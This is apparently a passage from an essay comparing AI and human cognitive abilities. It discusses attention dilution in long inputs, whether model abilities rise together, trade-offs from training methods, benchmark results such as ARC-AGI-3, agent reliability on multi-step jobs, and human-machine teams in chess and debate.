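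One likely cause resembles the limited activation that John Anderson used to explain the fan effect in human memory. A language model divides its attention among all the words in its input, and the shares always add up to 1. If the relevant word has a raw score s points above each of the others, its share among n words is

eˢ / (eˢ + n − 1)

When s is 10, the relevant word gets 96 per cent of the attention among 1,000 words but only 18 per cent among 100,000. If the model can raise s to 15, the share among 100,000 words rises to 97 per cent. But dilution cannot be the whole explanation. Yufeng Du and colleagues reported in 2025 that accuracy still fell when they prevented models from attending to the irrelevant text.

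The models in these experiments are now old and their exact scores are out of date, but the results are still good evidence that machines face trade-offs of their own. However, the losses on long texts begin after thousands of words, while a person can hold about four unfamiliar items in mind. This supports the weak reading of the premise about other thinkers and counts against the strong one.

### Whether models' abilities rise together

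Models that are unusually good at one kind of test tend to be better at the rest too, which is the opposite of what we would expect if improving one ability usually harmed others. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one common factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in models' scores on standard tests. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* examined 21 models on dimensions such as attention, spatial reasoning and knowledge of various subjects. The best scores rose in every group of dimensions, almost always in a straight line and with no plateau. However, the study used only text-based tests and left out some important models, including Claude.

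Abilities can be positively correlated across models, as they are across people, and still compete with each other, because newer models have generally had more computing power and better training, which improve all abilities at once.

Negative relationships between abilities can also be misleading. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found in 2025 that, after he adjusted for general capability, Claude models tended to be better at long tasks that require tools and worse at vision and mathematics. This might reflect a trade-off or Anthropic's choice of what to work on. Adjusting for a general factor also produces such contrasts automatically, including in people's test scores.

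A better test is to train copies of one model in different ways, as Maggie Huan and colleagues did in 2025, using only mathematics. Copies that learned to imitate worked solutions often got worse at other tasks, while copies that learned from whether their answers were correct mostly kept their other abilities, and some improved. Since the starting model and the subject were the same, the loss came from the training method and not from a fixed limit on what the model could hold.

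### Many tasks, whole jobs and people with tools

Machines have now passed experts on many tasks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software tests and structured medical diagnosis among them. It describes these tasks as bounded, well specified and possible to evaluate, whereas much human work has none of these properties.

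In late August 2026, the *Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* put the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, but warned that this result reflects recall across a whole field more than the ability to do science. On long practical tasks, the models were about level with educated non-specialists. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average people but remained below experts. Astra, released a few days later, may have narrowed the gap with experts, but ARC-AGI-3 measures only part of the same skill. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra can do everything a person can, since the benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear endings.

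People also keep an advantage in work that combines many steps. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, still fail about one attempt in three. An agent that gets each step right 96 per cent of the time completes a ten-step job only 66 per cent of the time. An agent can therefore be better than people at most of the steps and still be worse at the whole job.

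Machines' abilities can stay as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect and still all exceed the human level, if the weakest keep improving. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, the best models gain about 0.8 points a year. At that rate, a model that started 2 points ahead of experts at its best task and 2 points behind at its worst would catch up with them at its worst task in two and a half years, with the same gap between its best and worst tasks. The calculation assumes that every ability improves at the same speed, which is doubtful for skills that are hard to measure.

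Comparisons also depend on which tools people are allowed to use. Human participants in the ARC-AGI-3 tests had no notes or programming tools. In one extra set of runs, Astra could write its own code, and it built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize rightly treats those runs as a test of the model and its tools together. People might also have done better with a computer.

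People can also learn from machines. In *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, Bilalic and Vaci (2024) analyse 2.8 million decisions by elite chess players and argue that AI has improved human play. Debaters who studied an AI that had beaten them gained much less, although they had only two four-hour sessions.

To find out whether people with tools can keep up with machines, researchers have to compare the person alone, the machine alone and the two together. According to Alexander, teams of people and computers could still beat either one alone long after Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. But when a program is more than 600 rating points stronger than any person, a person who overrules it is usually making a mistake. Likewise, a debater who copied the AI's replies would persuade people about as well as the AI does, but would add nothing.
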